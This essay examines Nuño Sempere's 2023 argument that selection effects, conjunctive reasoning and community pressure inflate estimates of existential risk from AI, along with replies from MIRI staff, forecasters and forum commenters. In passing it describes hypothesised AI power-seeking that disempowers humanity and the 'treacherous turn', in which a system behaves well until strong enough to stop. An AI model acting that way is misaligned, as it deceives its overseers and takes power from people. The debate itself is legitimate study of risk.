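# Nuño Sempere's argument that selection effects inflate estimates of existential risk from AI

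## What Sempere argued in 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. People who study this risk often state their own probability, informally called P(doom), and their estimates range from below 1% to nearly 100%. Nothing like this has happened before, so nobody can check these estimates against past outcomes. A newcomer has to judge the arguments behind them, and also how those arguments, rather than others, came to circulate.

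Nuño Sempere took up that last question at the beginning of 2023. He was then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which works on forecasting and estimation, and belonged to Samotsvety, a forecasting group interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) explained his unease about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He had recently met someone at a social event who put the figure for 2070 at 96%. Sempere still thought the risk was important, but he objected to treating it as close to certain.

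Sempere published the essay on his own site and on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism movement. Many members of the movement regard AI as a leading danger. He was responding to a worldview that came largely from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early organisation arguing that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic.

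Sempere gave three reasons to distrust predictions of doom from AI. First, they depend on long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts. Second, the arguments that reach the public are distorted by a selection effect, which arises when the process that filters what we observe is related to what we want to know. Third, the community around AI risk pressures its members to believe the predictions. He based this last claim mostly on the San Francisco Bay Area and on the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran reasoning workshops and had close ties to MIRI.

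### Long chains and loose concepts

A risk is conjunctive if several things must all go wrong before the catastrophe happens, and disjunctive if any one of several things would be enough. A conjunctive model multiplies the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, so adding a step can only lower the total probability. In a disjunctive model, adding a route to disaster can only raise it. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* entry gives Joe Carlsmith as the conjunctive example and Nate Soares of MIRI as the disjunctive one. Sempere's first reason starts from the disagreement between these two.

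Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a report in April 2021 that broke the risk by 2070 into six conditions:

1. Building AI systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan, and an understanding of what power over people would bring them becomes possible and affordable.
2. Strong incentives exist to build and deploy them.
3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy.
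4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity.
6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a three-step version of the same argument and gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

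Soares also objected to the method of multiplying the steps' probabilities. If a forecaster wants to look reasonably uncertain and gives each step a probability near one half, the answer for *n* steps will be near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares, following others at MIRI, called this the multi-stage fallacy. He added that the steps are correlated. If the first surprising steps come true, they probably have a common cause, and the later steps should then get probabilities close to 1. As a corrective, he proposed writing out survival as a conjunction too. For example, if humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and someone cautiously assigns these 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is 22.5%.

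Carlsmith replied in the same document that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery, is a true conjunction, so a forecaster should multiply the probabilities. He thought the case for doom had at least two separate parts, that AI arrives and that everyone then dies of it, and that three was close to the minimum. He also doubted Soares's survival example, because humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, a research community of middling competence could still solve an easy version of the problem.

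Soares filled in all six of Carlsmith's steps off the cuff and got about 69%, not far below the 77% he got from three steps. The number of steps makes little difference to the estimate of someone who is already confident, though it matters a great deal for someone who hedges at each step. So the charge of fallacy is a reason to suspect low answers from long decompositions, but it doesn't support the 95% estimates, which need arguments about AI.

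Sempere wrote that when a decomposition gives a low number, either the method is biased or the subject really does have several hurdles, and that one should put some probability on each explanation. He leaned towards the second, because a big catastrophe caused by AI and human extinction following from it looked to him like two distinct steps. He was bothered by a feeling in his social circle that Soares had settled the matter. A commenter who worked on research communications at MIRI replied on the EA Forum that Soares's arguments were good but that "debunked" was too strong a word. The commenter also agreed that nobody should assume in advance that a risk is conjunctive or disjunctive, so the two sides were closer on this point than the essay suggests.

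MIRI's work began in the 2000s, before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, came to dominate the field. The arguments Sempere had absorbed seemed to him to be about something like AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a perfect reasoner, or a much stronger Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules. He allowed that thinking about such machines is a good way to generate things that could go wrong, but said it does not demonstrate that they will. He was unsure which of the old fears carried over to neural networks: alien values, a drive for world domination, rapid self-improvement, or the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The MIRI commenter thought deep learning made doom more likely, because it produces opaque systems and gives their makers few ways to control what happens inside them.

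Sempere also described a related habit that he called reasoning "in the limit", which is to argue that because an arbitrarily intelligent machine would be extremely dangerous and AI keeps improving, AI will at some point become extremely dangerous. He accepted this argument but doubted that it shows much about systems of the next decade or two, because long-run dangers may first appear in limited and milder forms, and because AGI might prove as transformative as the industrial revolution without being maximally transformative. The MIRI commenter answered that a milder early period helps only if people use it to prevent the later systems or make them safe. Otherwise, the weakness of present-day AI is a reason to expect the danger later rather than never. That seems right as far as it goes, so this part of Sempere's case bears more on estimates of the risk by a near date than on estimates of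 the eventual risk.

Sempere used an example from economics to show how a persuasive chain of reasoning can break in ways the argument itself doesn't reveal. Georgists want to fund government entirely from a tax on the value of land. They argue that the tax should distort nothing, because the supply of land is fixed and an owner's decisions don't affect what the bare site is worth. The reasoning looks sound and has persuaded many people, but somebody has to measure the value of the site, and this can introduce inefficiency. Sempere took a subtler flaw from the economist David Friedman, which is that the tax rewards each owner's counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference that owner makes given what everybody else has done. It should instead reward the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. If two buildings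 are worth 10 together and nothing apart, each owner's counterfactual contribution is 10, which adds up to 20, while the Shapley value gives each of them 5.

The example is a good reason to be less confident in the conclusion of such a chain, but it doesn't show whether that conclusion overstates or understates the risk. Loose concepts can hide a route to disaster as easily as an obstacle to one. Sempere partly conceded this when he wrote that unknown unknowns should pull a very high probability back towards 50%. That counts against estimates of 80% or 96%, but by itself it wouldn't justify going down to 10%.

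### Selected people and selected arguments

Readers often merge two different complaints about bias in this field. The first is that people who publish estimates of AI risk chose to enter the field, the debate or the survey, while people who think the risk negligible mostly do other things. Commenters on LessWrong had said this well before 2023. When the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, polled participants at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median answer was 5% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. One commenter objected that anyone who attends such a conference already takes such risks seriously. Another pointed out that most participants were experts on asteroids, nuclear weapons and other dangers, with no special stake in AI. In a 2020 thread on forecasts, a commenter observed that readers choose which experts to listen to partly by what those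 experts' estimates are likely to be, and so expected the published numbers to be too high, though not by enough to need a massive correction.

Sempere's main complaint was that a small, intelligent community had put a great deal of time into the case for danger, while no comparable group had worked as hard on the case against it. The available arguments are therefore filtered evidence, meaning evidence that reaches us through a person or process that passes on one side more readily than the other. He linked to a blog post by Phil Trammell that models the effect, and quoted at length from a discussion within Samotsvety. One member compared the situation to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber full-time opponents, so even a fair-minded reader finds the defenders better prepared. The same member added that this does not settle whether the view is true,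 since defenders of evolution have also compiled thorough rebuttals of creationism.

The two complaints call for different remedies, though they are connected because people who walk away early never spend years sharpening their objections. Polling a random sample of the public or of scientists would deal with self-selected respondents. It would do little about a lopsided literature, since a random sample asked to read up on the question would still find a well-developed case on one side and a sketchy one on the other. The complaint about arguments doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. When the MIRI commenter took Sempere to be saying that pessimists suppress or avoid good counterarguments, he replied that he needed no conspiracy, conscious or otherwise, any more than he needed one to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God. The fault could be collective. Sempere (2025) later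 accused some individuals of biased evaluation, a separate problem from selection, writing on Bluesky that some people badly want particular AI threat models to be right and "kind of bend evidence to fit their notions".

Some sceptical writing did exist. The EA Forum (2020) topic page on AI risk scepticism includes Magnus Vinding's reading list against sudden AI takeoff, begun in 2017, a 2019 piece by Ben Garfinkel asking how sure the movement was "about this AI stuff", and a 2019 interview with the economist Robin Hanson. But these are the work of scattered individuals, which is compatible with Sempere's claim that no community had put effort into the sceptical case. Sempere also noted that Garfinkel, a standard example of a sceptic, still thought AI was a very big deal. If Garfinkel was among the most sceptical people in the discussion, people with much stronger doubts were largely absent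 from it.

### His numbers and his doubts about them

Sempere gave about 40% for advanced power-seeking AI becoming possible and affordable by 2070, which is close to Carlsmith's first condition, and "somewhere around 10% for doom". The second figure has no end date. If it also refers to 2070, it implies a 25% chance of doom once such systems are feasible, compared with 90% from Soares's numbers. The two would then disagree more about what happens after the technology arrives than about when it arrives. Sempere thought that probabilities of 70% or 80% and above for catastrophe "within our lifetimes" were "probably just incorrect, insofar as a probability can be incorrect".

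He offered no formula for getting from the higher numbers to his own. He did separate the probability that a model or argument yields from an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for other people's views and for the model being wrong, and he suggested that Samotsvety break the question down accordingly:

P(doom) = P(model sound) × P(doom if sound) + P(model unsound) × P(doom if unsound)

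Suppose, with invented inputs, that a model yields 80%, that there is an even chance the model is sound, and that the risk is 10% if it is not. The result is 45%. Sempere gave no values for these terms, and the result depends heavily on the risk if the model is unsound, which selection among arguments does not settle. He also wanted to know the independent impressions of people in the AI industry, meaning what they would believe from the arguments alone before giving weight to what others think. He did not try to isolate these impressions, and he suspected that the safety community had already influenced them. One commenter, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described already using an informal discount. The commenter found the pessimists' arguments fairly persuasive, deferred to them in part (moving an estimate towards that of people thought to know more), then lowered the result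 to account for worries like Sempere's, ending up near 5% for this century.

Sempere acknowledged several weaknesses in the essay. He said that putting a feeling into words can turn into rationalising it, and that he had mixed contentious points with obvious ones. He was also reacting to an "imperfectly digested understanding" of what people around MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong believed from 2016 to 2019, a view that perhaps nobody still held. To a large extent, he said, he was arguing with his past self, which limits how far the essay applies to anyone else's estimate in 2023, let alone now. He wondered whether he had argued himself into a position where other people's arguments could no longer change his mind. He also feared that a community able to spend weeks on a rebuttal would overwhelm a document he had written in a few days.

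That did not happen, as he later remarked in the EA Forum comments, where the discussion was long and mostly friendly. Sempere also posted the essay, *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, on The Motte, a debating site, and invited readers to tell him he was "the crazy one". The person who wrote the longest reply there did not address selection effects and argued directly that making neural networks safe is probably impossible. On the EA Forum, a reader asked Sempere whether he had thought of cross-posting to LessWrong, since its audience seemed important. He had decided against it but told the reader to go ahead, and the reader promised to do so that day. Searches turn up no LessWrong copy, but one may have been posted.

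## How filtering can make a case look stronger than it is

### Trammell's model

Sempere relied on a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell to model his main complaint. Trammell wanted to explain how most people who have engaged closely with a claim can believe it even when it is false. Noosphere89 (2025) later quoted the post at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* on LessWrong.

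Sempere starts with someone who comes across an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true, or that donors and gifted people can do more good through AI safety research than through anything else. This listener hears a first round of arguments and judges how compelling it is. The judgement equals the arguments' true strength plus a random error that averages zero across people. Listeners who are not impressed enough leave, while the rest explain what still seems wrong. An advocate or a search engine then supplies a second round of arguments in reply, and the process repeats.

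Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people start on a case with five rounds of argument, and 80% of those who hear each round accept it.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

In a survey of the 410 people who reached the fifth round, 80% would say they believe the claim. If 1,000 randomly chosen people all had to sit through every round, only about 328 (33%) would accept the whole case.

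Trammell found the pattern of departures more disturbing. When the case is a long chain of loosely defined steps, people drop out at different steps, and most observers accept any one of those steps. In the example, if a woman leaves at round two, four in five of the people who heard that round reject her objection, including all 328 believers. The same is true for people who leave at other rounds. Each sceptic therefore looks mistaken to nearly everybody who knows the reply to her objection, although sceptics outnumber believers by two to one.

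So far the example doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose instead that each round persuades 80% of its listeners if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. A randomly chosen person then accepts all five rounds with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, if the claim is true, and 0.7⁵, or 17%, if it is false. Learning that this person accepted all five favours the claim by about 1.95 to 1, enough to move somebody from even odds to 66%. But if the person was chosen from people who had already reached the fifth round, learning that they accepted it favours the claim by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14 to 1, which moves even odds to 53%.

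The missing evidence is how many people left. In this example, 410 of 1,000 listeners reach the last round if the claim is true and 240 if it is false, so anyone who knew both rates and counted the departures could easily tell which case they were in. In practice, nobody counts the people who read one article about AI risk and stop there.

The model casts less doubt on a believer's own judgement than it may seem to. A woman who has heard all five rounds and accepted each one still has the full 1.95 to 1 from her own assessments. But she would be wrong to treat the people around her as a random sample when weighing their agreement, because they came through the same filter.

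The example also assumes that a listener's errors are independent from one round to the next, but somebody with a taste for abstract argument could easily accept all five. In the extreme case, the same 800 people accept everything. A random group forced to listen would then contain 80% believers, so the filter would distort the overall picture less. But everybody who stayed past the first round would believe the claim whether or not it was true, so their agreement would carry no information. Charlie Steiner, commenting under the post by Noosphere89, suggested that people may instead sample all the arguments at different rates and lose patience with the whole, rather than quit over one bad round. He did not think this change made much difference.

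A weak opening can even protect the rest of a case from criticism. In a Twitter thread quoted by Noosphere89, the blogger 1a3orn argued that movements with worse early stages should meet fewer objections to their later ones. If only 20% of listeners accept the first round in the example, 200 people go on to the second, and 118 leave over the last four rounds instead of 472. The later arguments then have a quarter as many critics, although 80% of those who hear the final round still accept it. 1a3orn compared this with advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible first letter puts off people who would be too careful to send money. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, because fewer people bother to read him and his followers then notice that nobody has refuted him. 1a3orn thought that belief systems would drift into this pattern whatever their members intended. The argument doesn't show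 whether the case for danger from AI fits the pattern, and people who find the opening claims of that case strong will think it doesn't.

### Objections that nobody adds up

Sempere's second mechanism concerns the objections to AI doom. He had heard confident believers say that every newcomer has some personal reason for rejecting their theory, so they can convince each one, but only through individual conversation. He thought one would see this if the objections were strong when combined, even though each was weak on its own.

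As a made-up example, suppose the arguments for doom favour it by 8 to 1, and five people each hold one independent objection that halves the odds. If an advocate presents the full case to each of them separately, each will weigh it against only their own objection and put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of doom. If the five pooled their objections, the odds would be 8 to 32, or 4 to 1 against. Sempere wanted people to gather all the evidence for and against and then weigh it. He suspected that selection affects which evidence surfaces on each side, as well as which arguments people start with.

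Adding up the objections only works under conditions that Sempere did not discuss. The objections have to be independent, since five that rest on the same misunderstanding should count once. They also have to keep some force after the reply, since an objection with a complete answer should count for nothing, however many people raise it. Newcomers would be likely to raise a string of different objections if they were confused in different ways, but also if they each held part of a good case. To tell which is true, somebody would have to write the objections down together and work through the replies.

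Few people have a reason to work on criticising the case for AI risk. In *Motivation gaps*, the pseudonymous AI risk sceptic titotal (2024) attributed this shortage to the beliefs themselves. People who think humanity is in serious danger have an obvious duty to spread the word, raise money and prepare answers to common objections, while those who think the danger is small have no particular duty and will probably find climate change or global poverty more pressing than other people's mistakes about AI. In April 2024 titotal estimated that AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding, dozens of organisations and hundreds of full-time staff, while roughly no organisations were devoted to scepticism. The people who write criticism anyway tend to have another motive, such as fear, dislike, politics or fun, which is why so much of their criticism is hostile or lazy.

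The philosopher David Thorstad, who has published such criticism, agreed in the comments. He wrote that it took him at least a year to write anything good about effective altruism, in a research-only post that let him spend half his research time on longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters greatly for what we should do now. Most academics who find the ideas unpromising will never spend that much time on them, he wrote, so very good academics produce poorly informed criticism. Even careful work may get little attention. titotal noted that a hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar had set off mass discussion and several follow-up posts on the EA Forum, while Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will soon far outstrip humans, had drawn modest upvotes and a few comments.

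Another commenter, Larks, doubted that a lack of motivation explains the poor quality. Larks thought that the good work on both sides comes from people who were already committed to inquiry, and that the people behind much of the early advocacy about existential risk lost money and standing by it. This is a fair reason to doubt that a salary would turn an angry critic into a careful one, but it doesn't show how many careful people would take up the sceptical case if paid to.

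A gap in motivation doesn't show which side is right. The people who thought that certain refrigerant gases were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than the people who weren't concerned, and they were correct. titotal gave this example and also warned against explaining too much by motivation, which can't account for why the movement chose AI over other possible catastrophes and only partly explains why AI researchers worry. The suggested correction was to imagine how strong the understaffed side's case would be if it too had a hundred full-time advocates. titotal admitted that this is hard to imagine, and two people who try it could easily reach different answers.

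### The comparison with Christian apologists

The member of Samotsvety who compared AI risk with Christian apologetics guessed, in a discussion Sempere quoted, that most apologists, libertarians and Marxists sincerely feel they are winning the debate, because their list of frequently asked questions answers every common objection and their opponents have never heard of the best replies. One forecaster in the discussion said they had needed some time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God, and then more time to see why they fail.

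The filtering is more worrying the more capable the people who walk away are. Sempere's examples were neuroscientists who think the relevant abilities lie far beyond what larger networks can reach, machine learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect AI to be basically safe by default. Someone who puts the risk below one in a million when they first hear the case is unlikely to spend a career arguing against it. If an interviewer pressed such people for objections, their answers would probably be weak and the AI risk community would have good rebuttals, but after years of work their case might be much more competitive.

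Such filtering does not show that a view is false. Besides giving the example of evolution, Sempere acknowledged that the same selection would have applied to other contrarian scientific theories in their early days, including some that turned out to be right. He concluded only that a person who finds that the arguments clearly favour one side has learned less than it seems. A better clue would be whether people drift towards one side as they become better informed.

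The 2009 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers offers a rough check on the comparison. About seven in ten specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, against about one in seven philosophers overall. Deferring to the specialists, who know the arguments for God best, would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from deferring to the profession as a whole. The arguments might persuade those who study them closely, or believers might be more likely to choose the specialism. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it didn't record what philosophers believed before they specialised. Selection probably explains much of the gap, though, since most religious people acquire their faith long before they could have studied philosophy.

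The comparison with AI is also weakest here. Hardly anyone grows up in a family that believes in AI doom. The MIRI commenter wrote that the idea of machines rising up and killing everyone had sounded really weird and was hard to take seriously emotionally. If that is typical, fewer people come to the field already believing its conclusion than come to the philosophy of religion already believing in God. Trammell's filter can still operate, because it only requires that people react differently to the first round of argument.

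### Whether readers can judge for themselves

The MIRI commenter did not find the selection argument very persuasive. The commenter wrote that effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the field is old enough for people to have put a lot of effort into both sides. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance would matter a lot for the tenth argument and much less for the thousandth. Readers can also examine the arguments themselves. Every widespread claim is subject to some selection, but the commenter thought this usually means that finding the other side's best points takes a few more minutes on Google. The existence of many arguments for danger does not by itself show bias, since a true claim would attract many arguments too.

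The point about the thousandth argument is a good one if people have searched both sides to a similar depth. But the same commenter thought that the effort against AI risk, though perhaps larger in total, had been shallower, and had produced the sort of argument people come up with to win a conversation at work or write a popular editorial. If so, the sceptical side may still be near its tenth argument. An extra search would then find what sceptics have already written but miss what they could have written with years to spend on it.

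Sempere answered that the commenter's job title at MIRI was in research communications, while nobody drew a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to argue that MIRI was wrong. The commenter pointed to a long list of reasons for worrying less about AI, which had started as notes for friends in 2018 and which the commenter had published with a warning that it was itself heavily filtered evidence. Another participant thought one such post counted for little beside everything else that MIRI had written about the risks. The commenter replied that counting was the wrong method. People who think the risk is extremely high should honestly set out their main reasons, and most of those will be reasons for alarm. To know whether to discount them, a reader needs some account of how the authors came to their views, and the number of pages on each side doesn't supply one. (The commenter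 gave such an account for MIRI, which turns on its incentives.)

The commenter then warned Sempere against reasoning in a way that no evidence could change. Under such reasoning, a reader who sees more arguments for doom than for hope suspects the pessimist of hiding reasons for hope, but a reader who sees equal numbers decides that the pessimist can't really believe in a high probability of doom.

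Sempere had not accused anyone of hiding anything, but he replied that a reader still can't ignore that the evidence has been filtered. He would still give weight to empirical findings, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments, but much less to weak or fuzzy arguments. He could also follow AI progress himself and consult sources he thought were less filtered. He was willing to accept that people with a high P(doom) sincerely believed it, but he felt no need to defer to them.

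Sempere can discount arguments put forward by a dedicated group and still be persuaded by several kinds of evidence. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. A dedicated group will probably find a plausible-sounding argument in either case. If the chance is 95% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, hearing the argument favours the claim by only about 1.06 to 1. But nobody can produce a valid proof of a false theorem, so a proof is equally strong evidence whoever supplies it. In 2023, however, the case for near-certain doom consisted largely of informal arguments about systems that did not yet exist, which is the kind of evidence Sempere discounts most.

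How much to discount also depends on the reader. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that people who have studied their opponents' points and found them weak can set aside the fact that those opponents disagree. An outsider who can't tell who is right has good reason to lower their confidence, but shouldn't expect a researcher who has studied the arguments to do the same. This fits Trammell's model, in which a person's own assessments keep their weight but the consensus among people who engage with the topic loses most of its weight. Filtering still affects the researcher, though, because they can only have studied objections that somebody bothered to make.

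In the September 2025 discussion, Raemon, a long-standing LessWrong member, treated the quality of those objections as evidence. Raemon had held off accepting the case for AI risk for a while because it was complicated, and a clever arguer might have made it persuasive even if it was false. Over about four years, Raemon read the replies, including those of the economist Robin Hanson, and took the critics' opinions less seriously because they did not seem to understand or address the main points.

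Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for the arguments they fail to answer. But titotal's account of motivation predicts poor critics whether or not those arguments are right. If hardly anyone is willing to spend a year learning the subject in order to reject a claim, the published rejections will be poor even when the claim is wrong, and reading more of them adds little. Noosphere89 concluded that the filter is so hard to remove that arguments can supply only very limited evidence. The post adds that a few exceptional people account for much of the progress in some fields, so a small group that understands more than everyone else can look, from outside, just like a small group that has fooled itself.

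By 2025 Raemon had found some critics who engaged with most of the real points. None persuaded Raemon that AI was anything other than a huge and extremely risky development, though some offered ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it. Their failure to persuade Raemon is weak evidence against Sempere, because if the filter had been hiding a decisive case for scepticism, better critics should have started to reveal parts of it. The evidence is weak because Raemon had been through all the earlier rounds of argument.

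## Social pressure, recruitment and incentives on both sides

### Moving to the Bay Area

Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see AI as more dangerous, and he took this as a sign of social pressure. He suspected that leaders of the movement there treat belief in early AGI and high risk as the rational position. In a community that prizes rationality, this gives newcomers a strong reason to be persuaded and to think of more arguments on the same side. He also thought that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt their hosts' unusual beliefs, whether true or false.

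If Sempere is right, a change of mind after the move is poor evidence about the risk from AI, because newcomers would raise their estimates almost as often if the risk were low.

But Sempere did not count the people who moved or compare their estimates before and after. Some may have moved because they were already worried. Others may have learned something from colleagues who work on the problem, just as people who join a physics laboratory change their minds about physics, mostly for good reasons.

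The MIRI commenter, Rob Bensinger, agreed that some social distortion existed but thought there was more of it outside the community, in the opposite direction. He said that having time to work through concrete scenarios, and peers to discuss them with, made him better able to weigh the arguments without relying on what they superficially resembled. On this account, joining the community relieves some of the pressure from outside it. Bensinger called this autobiography and said that if Sempere felt pushed to accept AI risk, he would assume Sempere was right about his own experience.

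Somebody replied that the distortion might be concentrated on AI. A community can learn to resist ordinary social pressure and still be vulnerable on its central topic, where friendships and jobs may depend on the answer. So a good record on other subjects wouldn't show that the community's views on AI are undistorted, though the reply gives no evidence that they are distorted.

### ESPR, CFAR and "updating on virtue"

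Sempere defended "updating on virtue", his term for giving people's arguments more or less weight depending on how morally and intellectually virtuous they seemed. He used this impression to judge whether they were arguing in good faith or from a desire to control others. He thought that some people he had met around CFAR were not particularly virtuous and would go to great lengths to convince others that AI mattered.

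Much of Sempere's experience came from taking part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that CFAR organised until 2019. He was "a bit freaked out" by how far the camp cut people off from their normal lives, which he thought made them more pliable.

Sempere also quoted a Facebook comment by a CFAR co-founder who had since left. The co-founder alleged that the organisation's real drive was to "keep running workshops that wow people", with a usually hidden aim of making them scared about AI in a particular way and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. The co-founder also alleged that staff treated participants like children and arranged the workshops to suppress objections, and saw CFAR's open turn to existential risk in 2016 as an incomplete step towards honesty. Sempere wrote that ESPR had at times been somewhat more dysfunctional than this, particularly before 2019.

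An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these problems, and Sempere added this to the essay. Bensinger attended two CFAR workshops and thought the one in 2013 was decent and the one in 2018 excellent. Neither struck him as dishonest or designed to impress. He had heard conflicting stories about CFAR and did not trust every former employee to report accurately. Still, he thought the co-founder's account described a realistic way an organisation like CFAR could go wrong, and he wanted to hear from other early staff. Another commenter found CFAR useful and blamed its failings partly on amateur management.

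Sempere called his conclusion a personal update that he did not necessarily expect to generalise, which seems the right scope for it. A reader who has to take somebody's word about AI should care whether that person is trying to find out what is true or to recruit, but the speaker's character matters much less when the reader can check the argument. Zealous recruiting is also poor evidence that a belief is false, because anyone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would have a strong reason to recruit.

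### Careers advice and what "many experts" think

Sempere thought similar worries might apply to other groups that try to persuade people, including 80,000 Hours, but he had little experience of them and sensed that they had not gone wrong as CFAR had. One commenter was less comfortable with 80,000 Hours, and felt on "particularly uncharitable days" that it had become a recruitment platform for careers in AI and longtermism, whereas around 2015 it had seemed a more open guide for a wider audience. Many of its readers are impressionable students, so the commenter wanted it to be open about any deliberate change of strategy.

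An adviser at the charity who also managed other advisers replied that it would be a big mistake to think of the job as charismatic persuasion. The adviser said they gave reasons and levels of confidence, pointed out trade-offs, usually without recommending a choice, and tried to stop people from deferring when they shouldn't.

Another commenter described objecting to a claim in a review of software engineering careers, on which 80,000 Hours had invited comments. The review said that many experts "now" think current machine-learning methods could reasonably be expected to lead to transformative AI. The commenter objected that "now" implied a growing share of experts, without evidence. By the commenter's account, one of the main people behind the AI company Anthropic replied that the share was growing and that such an important point should not be lost to "measurability bias". 80,000 Hours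 kept the sentence without a source.

The review's author replied that "many experts" was a weak claim and rested on more than one person's word. In surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave roughly a one-in-four chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036. The author had also spoken to other people in the field and believed that earlier researchers had not expected machine learning to get that far. He or she accepted that the surveys alone could not establish a trend, since none dated from before 2016, and that the claim should probably have had a footnote. The author was also worried about selection bias towards early dates for AI.

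The critic had thought all along that the claim was probably right, but objected to the standard of evidence and to any sample of experts that includes AI safety researchers and leaves out developers who reject their concerns. This minor case fits Sempere's complaint, since an insider's confidence took the place of a source without anyone needing to be dishonest.

The same commenter thought that somewhere between 20% and 80% of effective altruists misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The thesis shows at most that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but these people thought it showed that one is extremely likely. One of them was apparently a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours. The range is wide because it is one person's impression.

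### Who gains from high and low estimates

Bensinger answered the charge of bias mainly by pointing to MIRI's history. Its founders wanted to reach AGI as fast as possible, so they had a reason to think AGI important but none to think it frightening. Within a few years Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading thinker, re-examined his assumption that AGI would go well and rejected it. MIRI's first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, had liked its optimism about technology and stopped giving when he found it too gloomy. Bensinger did not think MIRI had more money in 2023 than it would have had if it had stayed optimistic.

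This is good evidence that money did not produce MIRI's pessimism. It is weaker evidence about why the pessimism lasted, because giving up a belief can later cost people money even if adopting it did too. In a later EA Forum discussion, a commenter argued that Yudkowsky and Soares depend on donors who are afraid of AGI because their skills don't transfer easily to other work. Engineers who advance AI could more easily move into safety research.

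Sempere's income also depends on concern about catastrophes. In an October 2025 Bluesky post, he thanked his "American overlords" for financing his interest in anticipating large-scale risks. The next month he remarked on people who bend evidence to fit AI threat models, but he named nobody and gave no example, so the remark adds little to the case.

Bensinger thought the incentives in effective altruism had changed. Around 2010, talking about AI killing everyone made people sound like cranks and did nothing to help the movement fight malaria or factory farming. By 2023 its biggest funders were very worried about AI, and the safest position socially was a moderate probability of doom, high enough to look serious but lower than MIRI's. Some groups of friends looked down on any concern about AI, while others looked down on a P(doom) below 90%. If he is right, moderate estimates such as Sempere's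 10% are also socially convenient in much of the movement.

Bensinger thought that money and status both encourage machine-learning researchers to call their work safe, perhaps while admitting minor risks to sound reasonable. He considered this the most important selection effect, because these researchers far outnumber people working on existential risk and outsiders naturally defer to them. But he also thought that many of them avoid the subject because they want to look respectable. This silence hides some researchers' worries and leaves the sceptical case undeveloped, which was Sempere's original complaint.

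One EA Forum commenter thought the movement should pay more attention to how many people in industry are unconcerned, since Google's engineers probably understand AI software better than most safety researchers do. In the thread that Sempere started on The Motte, the commenter magic9mushroom, who put AI doom by 2100 at about 30%, argued that industry workers' lack of concern might mean little, because people who expect advanced neural networks to destroy the world will mostly choose not to build them. Magic9mushroom added that those already in the job have a motive to reject the argument, because accepting it would mean quitting.

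Suppose 1,000 engineers could work on advanced AI and half of them are worried about it. If 10% of the worried and 40% of the unworried take such jobs, the labs hire 50 worried engineers and 200 unworried ones. A survey of staff would then find 20% worried, compared with 50% of the people qualified for the work. The commenter thought this effect probably outweighed any influence the AI safety community has had on opinion in industry.

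Another participant on The Motte pointed to an incentive on the other side. They argued that climate change and nuclear weapons already have plenty of powerful people working on them, so someone seeking status from important work may do better with AI, where more dramatic warnings attract a larger audience. They added that a belief in AI risk could still be sincere, and even correct. In another discussion, an EA Forum commenter observed that explanations based on incentives are easy to reverse, since safety organisations gain from a high estimate and AI developers from a low one. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how much each incentive changes what people say.

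### Pay and employment at AI companies

Some people who fear AI go to work for the companies that build it. Carlsmith, whose 2021 report put the risk by 2070 at about 5%, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he had shared the post with communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. He intended to keep his finances such that he could comfortably leave, or see Anthropic's shares fall, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

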